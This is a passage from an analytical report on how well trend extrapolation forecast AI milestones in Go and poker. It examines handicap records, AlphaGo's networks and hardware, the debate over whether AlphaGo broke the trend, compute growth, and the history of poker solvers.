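In this formula, n is the number of games in which the program has tried the move, w is the number of those games it won, N is the number of games played from the position, and c is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well, and the right-hand term favours moves the program has rarely tried. If one move has won 60 games of 100 and another 5 of 10, they score 0.82 and 1.19 with c set to 1. The program therefore tries the second move next, and returns to the first if the second keeps losing. The same rule applies to each reply, so the search goes deepest along the lines that are best for both players. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the rule in September 2006, adapting mathematics for choosing between slot machines.

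Go programs now played better when given more computing. Wedd says faster processors had improved them little between about 2000 and 2006. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, author of the Go program Leela, writes in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that the programs' strength scaled with hardware for the first time. Grace reports gains of about 100 Elo points per doubling of computing, with smaller gains as the search grew.

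The older programs fell behind within months. In Drake (2014), a mailing-list exchange, David Doshay recalls the results of his conventional program SlugGo, which ran on 72 processor cores. SlugGo won every full-board tournament it entered on KGS, an online Go server, from June 2005 to May 2006. In December 2006 it came third, behind Monte Carlo programs, and in March 2007 it came eighth.

KGS ranks are a second record, and in some ways a better one, because programs there play many rated games against ordinary humans. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012) reposts an article by the programmer Chris Ball that gives Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in February 2012. Another Zen account reached 6 dan a month later. The 2012 ranks agree well with the 5.5 dan implied by the win over Takemiya.

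### Forecasts from 2005, 2011 and mid-2014

All but one of the forecasts below come from least-squares lines through the handicap table, with Ing results dated to November and later results to the middle of their year. The other uses Zen's KGS ranks instead of the table, with 9 dan as the threshold. The ratios use the match against Lee Sedol or, alternatively, the match against Ke Jie in May 2017, the year Grace gives for superhuman play.

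| Cutoff | Record extended | Forecast | Ratio, March 2016 | Ratio, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2005 | Handicaps, 1991–2000 | 2018.7 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| End of 2011 | Handicaps, 1991–2011 | 2020.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| End of 2011 | Handicaps, 2008–2011 | 2019.3 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| End of 2011 | Zen on KGS, 2009–2011 | 2014.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Mid-2014 | Handicaps, 1991–2014 | 2019.3 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
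| Mid-2014 | Handicaps, 2008–2014 | 2017.9 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The 2005, 2011 and 2014 forecasts from the longest record give similar dates of late 2018, spring 2020 and spring 2019, all two and a half to four years after the match with Lee Sedol. But the ratio falls as the match gets closer, so the 2005 forecast is well within the band, the 2011 one is at its edge, and the 2014 one is outside it.

Luck played a large part in the pass from 2005. No program had improved on the Ing record for eight years by then, so a forecaster who used only the recent pace would have found no crossing date. A forecaster who added the latest game, a win by The Many Faces of Go at 15 stones in October 2005, and treated it as a full measure of strength would have forecast 2114.

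The forecast also depends on the opponents' ranks. Wedd lists the young players of 1991 as 5 dan, one rank below his usual figure for Ing trainees. With that change, the forecast moves from 2005 to the start of 2016, which is almost exactly right.

The pause also let the computer scientist John Tromp win a bet. In 1997 Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, wagered $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. At the Ing pace of one stone a year, programs would have caught him in 2003. Instead he beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010. He lost a rematch to Zen 3–1 in January 2012.

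Extrapolating from computing power gave a much worse forecast than extrapolating from strength over time. Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, posted a forecast of this kind in August 2008 in *How long until a computer beats a pro*. MoGo's programmers had found that doubling its computation let it win 63% of games against the undoubled version, a gain that Hearn took as half a stone. Gaining one stone therefore required four times the computing power, or about four years of hardware progress. Kim thought the next game would be hard for him at eight stones, so Hearn's calculation put parity 32 years away, in 2040.

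The ratio for that forecast is 0.24. Hearn allowed that better algorithms might shorten the forecast by a decade, but it would still fail. He also remarked that ten years seemed more reasonable intuitively, and that estimate passes, with a ratio of 0.76. Programs gained almost five stones between the end of 2008 and March 2012, although faster computers alone should have given them less than one.

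### Yamashita's forecast and Bostrom's

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in programs' strength up to 2011 and predicted a crossover about four years later, in 2015. The ratio is between 1.05 and 1.3, depending on when in 2011 the four years began, or between 1.35 and 1.6 if measured against the match with Ke Jie. His forecast passes either way. His date is close to the one from Zen's KGS ranks and several years earlier than the ones from handicaps.

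Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, at this rate, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". AlphaGo did it in less than two years. The ratio of actual to forecast time is 0.17 for the win over Lee Sedol and 0.29 for the win over Ke Jie, and the forecast fails in both cases.

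The later forecast was worse despite having three more years of data, partly because progress had slowed. Araki's doctoral thesis on computer Go, *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ* (2017), describes rapid improvement after 2006 and then hardly any from about 2012 to 2015. A Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence poster for a match in May 2015 still put programs at only 5 to 6 dan amateur (JSAI, 2015). The server on which programs play each other could not have shown the slowdown because it was offline between 2012 and 2015 (Yamashita, 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*).

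Players had not expected the pause. In March 2012 the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) polled 27 people on when a program would hold a steady 7 dan. Twenty-two said within two years, and one contributor thought even two years would mean a major slowdown. No program reached 7 dan until January 2016, when an experimental version of Zen held it briefly.

The slowdown accounts for only about two years of Bostrom's error. Had programs kept gaining a stone a year after Zen beat Takemiya, they would have been little more than one stone short by mid-2014. They were actually 3.5 stones short, and at Bostrom's rate they would have closed that gap at the end of 2017, not in 2024. The 2017 forecast would have had a ratio of 0.50.

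The other six or seven years come from the size of the gap he must have assumed. Gaining one dan a year for a decade implies that programs were ten ranks below the champion. He may have spaced the professional dans as widely as the amateur ones, though this is a guess. On that scale, a 6 dan amateur is ten steps from the top, one to reach 7 dan and nine to climb the professional ranks.

Yamashita's success also deserves less credit than it seems to, because he predicted the date well but was wrong about the path to it. If programs had followed a line that reached the level of top professionals in 2015, they would have been close to even with them by the end of 2014. Instead, programs were stuck at a four-stone handicap, and a technique he could not have known about in 2011 closed the gap.

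### Neural networks and the signals of 2014 and 2015

That technique was the deep neural network, which programmers trained on records of expert games to guess the next move. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey published a network that guessed 41–44% of moves correctly. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without searching ahead. Ten days later a team including researchers from DeepMind published one that guessed 55% of moves correctly and beat GNU Go in 97.2% of games.

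Those scores put the networks about 315 and 615 Elo points above GNU Go. GNU Go was a weak opponent by then, so the results did not show that a network alone could match Zen. They mattered because earlier pattern-learning methods had predicted moves less well, and because a network could be added to the tree search to guide it toward promising moves. In the mailing-list thread *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Yamashita replied "Incredible!" to the figures and called the combination with tree search interesting, though he thought the new network was about as strong as Clark's. From December 2014, a forecaster who followed this list had a reason to expect faster progress than the trend.

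For most of 2015, programs' results against professionals did not suggest that one would soon win without a handicap. In March, Crazy Stone lost to Chikun Cho with three handicap stones, and DolBaram beat him with four the same day. In May, Zen lost with three stones to Miori Shimosaka, a 2 dan professional. In September, Zen played three professionals with four stones and won one game, as Martin Müller reports in *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* (2015).

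The most discouraging result came in November, when DolBaram played Lian Xiao, a 7 dan professional from China. Lian won when he gave DolBaram four stones and again at five, and lost only at six. By Wedd's rules the gap was therefore about six stones, though the result also supports the suspicion that the former champions had made programs look stronger than they were.

In late 2015 Facebook's program darkforest, a network that played without search, held a KGS rank of 3 dan. With tree search added, it reached 5 dan within a few months, a climb that had taken Zen about two years, from 2010 to 2012. But darkforest was still catching up with the best programs, so the record that a forecaster should extend had not changed.

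AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result private until 27 January 2016.

### What a monthly forecast would have said

A line drawn at the end of December 2015 through the handicap results from 2008 to 2015 reaches zero in early 2019. Someone who gave weight to the move-prediction papers and to darkforest's quick rise might reasonably have said 2017 or 2018. All of these dates are too late, because the match was only ten weeks away, in March 2016, and a forecast had to fall before late May 2016 to pass. General opinion was further off. The Japanese survey *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016) describes a belief, after Cho's win at three stones, that programs were still about ten years from beating a professional without a handicap.

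By February 2016 the forecaster could use the ratings in DeepMind's Nature article, which Lee and colleagues report as 3140 for AlphaGo and 2908 for Fan Hui. Under Hearn's rule that a 63% score is worth half a stone, one stone is about 185 Elo points, so AlphaGo was about 1.25 stones stronger than Fan Hui. Fan Hui is 6⅔ dan on Wedd's scale, which puts AlphaGo near 7.9 dan in October 2015, a little over one stone short of the threshold.

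At one stone a year, this gap closes in November 2016. The date is later if the gap is measured by ratings. Lee and colleagues list Lee Sedol at 3525 a few months after the match, 385 points, or about two stones, above AlphaGo's October rating, and that gap closes in late 2017. Both forecasts fail badly against the March match but pass against the Ke Jie match, with ratios of about 1.7 and 0.7.

A forecaster in February would therefore have moved the predicted date one to two years earlier and still made Lee Sedol the favourite. Lee could expect to win about 90% of games against AlphaGo as it played in October. But the forecaster could not know how much the program would improve in the five months between October and the match, and the old pace of progress was a poor guide. A careful forecaster would have said that a program would probably pass the best human within two years, and that the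 result of the March match was much less certain than the ratings implied.

Even so, AlphaGo was less than one year ahead of the old trend in October. The line fitted in mid-2014 to the handicaps since 2008 puts programs 1.8 stones short at that date. AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee Sedol in March implies that it was about 1.3 stones stronger than him, roughly three years ahead of the line, although five games leave a wide margin of error.

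Other programs closed the gap soon afterwards, which suggests that the forecasts for 2018 and 2019 would have been late even without AlphaGo. Zen beat the 9 dan professional Koichi Kobayashi at three stones in March 2016 and another 9 dan, Cho Hye-yeon, at two stones in July. Before the end of the year it won one game of an even three-game match against Chikun Cho. It ran on a single machine with four graphics cards.

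## What AlphaGo's hardware and team size explain

Lines drawn through the handicap results in 2014 and 2015 put the defeat of the best human roughly two to three years later than it happened. AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than its rivals and had a much larger team, and a trend line doesn't account for either. Forecasters need to know how much of the error hardware and team size explain, because there are sometimes signs that a company is about to spend heavily, but fewer that a new method is coming.

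### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo adds two neural networks to the Monte Carlo tree search that Go programs had used since 2006. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the networks were trained and combined. The policy network predicts a strong player's move. After training on 30 million positions from the KGS Go server, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself and was adjusted towards the moves that led to wins. Without search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2 dan that simulates 100,000 games per move.

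The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete KGS games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same winner. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the self-taught policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

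During a search, AlphaGo repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.40 and another 0.05. After three tries, the first move's bonus is 0.10, still above the untried second move's 0.05. After nine tries it has fallen to 0.04, so the search now tries the second move unless the first has had better results.

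When the search reaches a new position, the value network scores it between −1 (lost) and 1 (won). AlphaGo also plays the rest of the game quickly with a simpler policy and averages the two scores. If the value network gives 0.4 and the quick game is lost, the position scores −0.3.

The team measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and playing the reduced versions against each other and against rival programs. All the versions below used one machine with 48 processor cores (CPUs) and eight graphics processors (GPUs), which ran the neural networks.

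| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and quick games | 2890 |
| Policy network and quick games | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and quick games | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |

The strongest rival program, Crazy Stone, had an Elo rating of 1929. A version of AlphaGo with only the policy network and quick simulated games was 487 points ahead of it, and the value network added another 474. Move-predicting networks like the policy network had been public since December 2014, while earlier Go programs had only much simpler ways of learning to judge positions. About half of AlphaGo's lead on one machine therefore came from the policy network, which an outsider could have known about.

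### One machine and many

The networks are slow. The policy network takes three milliseconds to suggest a move, 1,500 times as long as the simple policy in the quick games, so AlphaGo needed a lot of hardware. Silver and colleagues tested it with two seconds per move on these configurations:

| CPUs | GPUs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2890 |
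| 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The first four rows are for a single machine and the others are for clusters. The largest configuration is 987 points above the smallest, and more than half of that gain comes from adding the second GPU. With only one GPU, the 40 parallel searches had to queue for the networks.

The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui in October 2015 had 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. People often mistakenly quote the hardware of the largest version for that match, which had 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The mistake makes little difference to the estimated strength, since the largest version won only 53% of its games against the match version, a margin that could be due to chance.

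The cluster mattered much more against Fan Hui, who was rated 2908 on the same scale. AlphaGo was about level with him on one machine and 232 points ahead on the cluster used in the match. By the Elo formula, the single machine would have had about a 2% chance of winning all five formal games, and the cluster about 31%. These percentages are rough, because the ratings come from games with a few seconds per move, while the formal games gave each side an hour. Fan Hui also won two of five faster, informal games, which the news reports mostly left out.

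Rival programs used much less hardware than AlphaGo. In DeepMind's tournament, Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs, Pachi on 16 and Zen on eight, all without GPUs. They had access to the same type of machine as single-machine AlphaGo, and each used the best configuration it supported.

### The dispute over whether AlphaGo was ahead of trend

When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go and credited the observation to the AlphaGo paper. The paper's abstract says instead that the feat was "previously thought to be at least a decade away", which describes opinion rather than the trend. Measured against the handicap record, AlphaGo was about two to four years ahead of the trend.

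Yudkowsky's larger argument doesn't depend on the exact number of years. He later pointed out that AlphaGo contained very little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in Go programs' strength. In his view, steady, small technical advances can still produce a sudden jump in what a program can do.

Miles Brundage, who studied the measurement of AI progress, replied in early 2016 that observers should allow for hardware, data and effort before calling the result a leap. Nobody had reported running a Go program on hardware comparable to AlphaGo's cluster. DeepMind also had a large collection of KGS games and a team of 15 to 20 people, whereas Facebook had one or two people working on Go. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore meant comparing the best play from a very large budget with the best play from a small one. Brundage also noted that Yamashita's extrapolation from 2011 was off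 by only a year, but he allowed that, on the reported figures, AlphaGo might still be a few years early.

Later evidence weakens the part of Brundage's argument about data. He wrote that nobody would know how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind trained a version without them. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned only by playing itself and beat all the earlier versions, though its training took vastly more computing power.

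Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for smooth progress in a written exchange with Yudkowsky in 2021. Go programs had gained about a stone a year since 1980 and stood at 4 to 5 dan in 2012. About four years later, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, and extra hardware during play accounted for one of those stones. That left it only a stone or two short of the best humans. Go had received very little investment before, so Christiano expected a well-funded effort to move quickly.

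Yudkowsky suspected that somebody might have chosen handicap stones as the unit after the fact because they made the curve look smooth, and he asked what the chess record would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the Go graph he relied on dated from 2014.

But Christiano also conceded that, by his estimate, DeepMind was about ten years ahead of schedule. He put its best program of 2017 at 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead. He subtracted a few years for faster hardware and because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences, then added some back to reach about ten.

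At the 84 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found for Go programs since 1990, the same 3,200 points would take 38 years. Christiano's figure also measures how far programs had passed the best humans by the end of 2017, while a forecast of the match with Lee Sedol needs only the date when they drew level. His estimate of that date roughly matches the handicap record, and Yudkowsky's decade is too long.

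### Subtracting the hardware

Brundage's adjustment can be tested with measurements from before 2015. Grace's figure of about 100 points per doubling comes from experiments on Pachi, MoGo and a weaker program called FatMan. The gain shrank as the search grew, and it was also smaller on clusters without fast shared memory. Grace judged that hardware could account for around half of all progress in Go.

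Applying this to AlphaGo requires converting GPUs to CPUs. A 2015 GPU could do raw arithmetic perhaps 50 to 100 times as fast as a processor core. The table starts from Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs and adds 100 points per doubling. AlphaGo's actual lead over Crazy Stone was 961 points on one machine and 1,211 on the cluster that played Fan Hui.

| One GPU counted as | One machine: due to hardware | One machine: left over | Cluster: due to hardware | Cluster: left over |
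|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 900 | 520 | 690 |
| 50 CPUs | 380 | 580 | 830 | 380 |
| 100 CPUs | 470 | 490 | 920 | 290 |

In every row, between 290 and 900 points of the lead are left for new methods to explain. The one-machine figures are more reliable. If the rule worked for clusters, both versions would leave the same remainder, but the cluster's is about 200 points smaller in every row. Under the rule, going from one machine to the cluster, with about 22 times the GPUs and 25 times the CPUs, should add about 450 points. It actually added 250, so Grace's warning about clusters was correct.

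On one machine, then, 490 to 900 points remain to be explained. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with one amateur dan, so new methods added about two to four dan, which would have taken two to four years at the old pace of one dan a year. The low end, 490 points, is close to the 474 that the value network added.

Ratings based on games between programs may exaggerate AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs. Its lead of 1,211 points over Crazy Stone equals 5.3 dan, but measured against humans the jump was about 2.4 stones. On the usual conversion, the best programs of 2015 were 3.5 stones short of the top human players, and AlphaGo was a little over one stone short. If the exaggeration is the same throughout, methods account for only one to two stones. If the 2015 programs were six stones short, as Lian Xiao's games suggested, there is little exaggeration and the larger estimate of the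 methods' contribution holds.

Brundage wanted to see Crazy Stone or Zen run on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. By a rough estimate from Grace's figures, Crazy Stone would have gained at most about 520 points on 1,202 CPUs and reached 2450, still more than 450 points below Fan Hui. Matching AlphaGo would have taken about 4,400 times Crazy Stone's hardware, or 140,000 CPUs, and more if the gains shrank as hardware was added. With its new networks, AlphaGo was already close to professional strength on one machine with two GPUs, where it was rated 2738. Without those networks, even a cluster as large as AlphaGo's would not have been enough to beat a professional.

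Splitting the credit this way is also difficult because the gains from hardware depend on the methods. Neural networks gave AlphaGo a use for GPUs, while its rivals had no GPUs even when the machine had room for them. Methods can also change how much a program gains from more search. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero, found that doubling the search still added about 200 points to its final model, twice the earlier figure. At that rate, hardware would account for more than AlphaGo's whole lead, but nobody could have measured the rate before the new kind of program existed.

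The effect of team size is harder to subtract, because nobody has measured how many rating points an extra programmer adds. According to Grace, individuals or pairs wrote most Go programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone, and university groups wrote the rest. One or two people wrote Facebook's darkforest, and Zen, reportedly with neural networks of its own, won an even game against a former champion before the end of 2016. Judging by how soon these small teams caught up, the larger team and budget probably put DeepMind a year or two ahead. This estimate is uncertain because AlphaGo's published methods also helped later teams.

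### Whether anybody could have forecast the spending

If a forecaster in mid-2014 had known that a Go program would soon run on 22 times the usual hardware, they could have added about 450 points, or two stones, at 100 points per doubling. On the trend since 2008, the handicap was shrinking by 0.85 stones a year, so the extra hardware would have moved the forecast from late 2017 to mid-2015, and its lead-time ratio for the match with Lee Sedol from 0.50 to 1.6. The cluster actually added 250 points, which would have put the forecast at August 2016 and the ratio at 0.8.

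Knowing AlphaGo's budget would have corrected the forecast, but partly by luck. The adjusted trend line omits both the value network and the slowdown in ordinary Go programs in 2014 and 2015, which had opposite effects.

The forecaster would still have needed to predict the budget, most naturally from the record of computing power used to train AI systems. OpenAI first published such a record in 2018. It measures training in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. From 1959 to 2012, the computing power behind notable results doubled about every two years. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, the last system in that trend, used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, 300,000 times as much as the image-recognition network AlexNet used in 2012.

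Nobody had drawn this graph in 2014, but the figures behind it were in published papers. AlexNet used about 0.0056 units in 2012, and VGG, another image-recognition network, used about 0.098 in September 2014. Extending that growth of about fourfold a year to October 2015 gives about half a unit for a leading project. DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo's value network on 50 GPUs for a week, which by OpenAI's method comes to between 0.6 and 1.2 units. The rest of the training would add to that, but the total is still within a small multiple of the forecast. The 50 GPUs also fall within the range of 10 to 100 that OpenAI gives for large projects in 2014 to 2016.

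The same line extended to October 2017 gives about 8 units, and AlphaGo Zero used about 200 times that. Even if the value network took only a third of the computing power used to train the first AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero used 500 to 1,000 times as much as that system had two years earlier. OpenAI's own trend gives a hundredfold increase over two years.

Whether AlphaGo Zero counts as an exception depends on which projects it is compared with. It looks like the next step on OpenAI's graph, which shows results that used a lot of computing for their time. By late 2016 Google's translation system had used an estimated 79 units, and a line from AlexNet through that result reaches about 1,000 a year later, within a factor of two of AlphaGo Zero's figure. The translation estimate is weak, because OpenAI multiplied a smaller run by about 32 to allow for the larger data in the production system. If the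 line instead goes through Google's search for network designs, at 22 to 31 units, the forecast is too low by a factor of about ten. AlphaGo Zero also used far more computing than ordinary research did. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 0.089 units in June 2017, and AlphaGo Zero used almost 20,000 times as much four months later.

AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that AlphaGo Zero probably cost about $10 million, and that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Growth that fast depends on a few companies being willing to pay for it, and it can stop if one of them decides not to.

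None of these records covers the hardware a program uses while it plays, which is where AlphaGo was most unusual in October 2015. A forecaster would have had to guess that hardware from what was known about DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and DeepMind researchers co-wrote one of the move-prediction papers that December. According to the game-AI specialist Alex Champandard, experts at a meeting around the start of 2015 generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go. With this evidence, a forecaster could have assigned a fair probability to a large project within a year or two. The Nature article first made the size of the cluster public, six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol.

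## Extending poker win rates and the size of games solved

Poker has no long record of playing strength, mainly because luck outweighs skill in a short match. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard deviation of a single hand as about five big blinds in two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. A professional hopes to win about 50 thousandths of a big blind (50 mbb) per hand from a weaker opponent, and an edge of that size is two standard errors above zero only after 40,000 hands. Results vary even more in no-limit hold'em, where a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack.

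Programs also seldom met professionals. These are the main matches, with a minus sign where the program lost:

| Program | Year | Game | Hands | Result (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 2007 | Limit | 4,000 | Narrow loss | Up to 80 |
| Polaris | 2008 | Limit | About 6,000 | Narrow win | Up to 65 |
| Claudico | 2015 | No-limit | 80,000 | −92 | About 50 |
| DeepStack | 2016 | No-limit | About 45,000 | 492 | Under 125 |
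| Libratus | 2017 | No-limit | 120,000 | 147 | About 40 |
| Pluribus | 2019 | No-limit, six players | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |

Polaris, from the University of Alberta, won one match, tied one and lost two in 2007, then won three, tied one and lost two in 2008. The hand count for 2008 assumes matches of the same length as in 2007. Both years had too few hands to tell whether Polaris or its opponents were stronger.

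Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost 732,713 chips to the professionals it played. Ganzfried (2015), who helped to build the program, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* that the loss was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, which implies a standard error of about 50 mbb. The organisers had already reduced the effect of luck by dealing every hand twice with the cards swapped. The table's standard error for Libratus is Claudico's, scaled to the longer match.

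DeepStack's margin looks the most impressive, but it played professionals recruited through the International Federation of Poker, while Libratus played specialists in the two-player game. *DeepStack* (2017), by Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, tested significance for individual players only if they had finished at least 3,000 hands. A trend line through this table would mix three games and opponents of several skill levels. Before 2017 it would also have had only one published no-limit result, which is not enough to give a slope.

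### The size of the games solved

The size of the largest poker game that anyone had solved is a steadier record. Solving a game here means computing a strategy that no opponent can beat by more than a small margin on average. Researchers measure size in decision points, the situations a player can tell apart, so two deals that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards count as one.

| Year | Game | Decision points |
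|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Kuhn poker, with three cards | 12 |
| 2005 | Rhode Island hold'em, invented for research | 3.94 million |
| 2012 | A simplified limit hold'em | 38 billion |
| 2015 | Full limit hold'em | 13.8 trillion |

The oldest computer method listed every complete strategy and compared them in pairs. This is impractical even for small games, because a toy game with 288 decision points has more than 10^86 strategies. In the 1990s Daphne Koller and colleagues found a formulation for which the computation needed grows only polynomially with the game's size. Even so, Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote in 1997 that it was "unlikely that we will ever be able to" solve full-scale poker.

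The figure for 2012 came from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which researchers introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself, and at each decision point it records a regret for every action, which is how much better it would have done by always choosing that action. It then chooses each action with positive regret in proportion to that regret. If the regrets are −20 for folding, 10 for calling and 30 for raising, it calls a quarter of the time and raises the rest. Averaged over many rounds, its play approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat. CFR's memory use is proportional to the number of decision points, rather than to the square of that number as in the older method.

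From 2005 to 2012, the size of the largest solved game grew 3.7-fold a year. A forecaster who extended that rate at the end of 2012 would have expected a solution of the full game at the start of 2017. Bowling and colleagues published one in January 2015, so the lead-time ratio is 0.51, which only just passes.

The pass depends on using the right threshold. The full game has 319 trillion decision points, or 13.8 trillion after merging equivalent ones, such as hands that differ only in which suit is which. The figures for the earlier games leave out such duplicates, so the matching threshold is 13.8 trillion. Using 319 trillion instead moves the forecast to 2019 and the ratio to 0.32.

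At least some experts were no more optimistic than the trend line. In March 2013, *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, by Burch, Johanson and Bowling, showed how to solve limit hold'em with less than 16 GB of memory, but called the time needed "currently too large". All three then worked on the solution that appeared less than two years later.

The advance came from a better algorithm and much more computing power. Oskari Tammelin's variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero, so in the example above folding can return as soon as it becomes the better choice, without first making up the 20. Compression cut the storage needed from 262 terabytes to 11. The team then ran 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days, or 900 core-years, whereas the 2012 solver had run on commodity hardware.

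### Exploitability by year

For limit hold'em, researchers could compute exploitability exactly from 2011. The table gives the lowest figure that Bowling and colleagues list for each year.

| Year | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability (mbb per hand) | 276 | 235 | 441 | 135 | 106 | 37 | 0.99 |

"Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved" set the threshold for a solution at 1 mbb (a thousandth of a big blind) per hand. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of five big blinds per hand, luck can shift that player's average result by about 1 mbb per hand at the 95% confidence level, so no human could tell a strategy that loses less than that from a perfect one.

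The shape of the curve strongly affects the forecasts. Exploitability, unlike a rating, cannot fall below zero. That favours a straight line through the logarithms, which assumes a constant percentage fall each year, over one through the raw values. The forecasts below use both lines and assume that somebody had measured each program's exploitability by the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Record extended | Forecast | Lead-time ratio |
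|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2005 | Size solved, 1950 and 2005 | about 2071 | 0.14 |
| End of 2011 | Exploitability, straight line | 2014.9 | 1.0 |
| End of 2011 | Exploitability, logarithms | 2031.2 | 0.16 |
| End of 2012 | Size solved, 2005 and 2012 | 2017.0 | 0.51 |
| End of 2012 | Exploitability, straight line | 2013.8 | 2.6 |
| End of 2012 | Exploitability, logarithms | 2023.0 | 0.20 |

Only two of the six forecasts pass. The nearly perfect one uses the less sensible curve, and the same curve fails when extended from a year later, after one more good result. The logarithmic line is more defensible, but extending it from 2012 gives a date eight years too late, because the next program cut exploitability 38-fold in two years.

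These forecasts, like those based on the endgame databases in checkers, estimate when researchers will solve the game. Programs can overtake the best players long before that. Polaris narrowly lost to professionals with an exploitability of 276 and narrowly beat them with 235, six and a half years before the game was solved.

For no-limit hold'em, the gap between the two events is very large. The version used in computer competitions has more than 10^160 decision points. Even at the faster pace that includes the 2015 solution, about fivefold a year, the trend would not reach that size until around 2230.

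### What Claudico's loss implied for 2017

At the end of 2016, someone forecasting progress in no-limit hold'em could use Claudico's loss to human players and the results of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006. An earlier version of Claudico had won the 2014 contest, beating every other entrant by a statistically significant margin. Claudico's builders still could not predict how it would do against people. Ganzfried, one of them, writes that before the match "we really had no idea what to expect."

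The contest doesn't measure progress from one year to the next, because entrants play only each other. The gaps between leading programs are a rough substitute. In 2016 the winner, Baby Tartanian8, also from Carnegie Mellon, beat the runner-up, Slumbot, by 12 mbb per hand, and no margin among the top three exceeded 24 mbb. If a year of work also gained 12 to 24 mbb against professionals, Claudico's deficit of 92 mbb would have closed between early 2019 and the end of 2022.

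Libratus won on 30 January 2017. Measured from the end of 2016, the ratios are 0.04 and 0.01. Measured from Claudico's match in May 2015, they are 0.45 and 0.23, so the forecast fails even on this more generous measure. The method is also weak because a program's margin against another program may not carry over to matches against humans.

Claudico lost by less than some top specialists had lost to each other. Doug Polk, one of its four opponents, had beaten another leading professional by 247 mbb per hand in 2013, and Dong Kim, another of the four, had won a similar challenge by 139. However, each of those challenges lasted 15,000 hands, which is a small sample.

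### Why the contest results and exploitability disagreed

In December 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a method that needs little computation to estimate how badly an ideal opponent could beat a no-limit program. The results were much less encouraging than those from earlier measures.

The tester, called local best response, has access to the program's strategy. It starts by treating all 1,326 possible two-card hands as equally likely for the program, except those that contain the tester's own cards. After each of the program's actions, it updates these probabilities using how often the program would take that action with each hand. It then makes the bet with the best expected result, assuming that nobody bets again. That assumption is crude, but the tester plays by the ordinary rules, so a perfect opponent could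 win at least as much as it does.

The tester, which knew each program's strategy, won more than 3,180 mbb (over three big blinds) per hand from every contest program it played, including those that had finished within 24 mbb of each other. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb. The contest order was also an unreliable guide to these losses, since Slumbot had beaten Act1, the third-placed program, but lost more to the tester.

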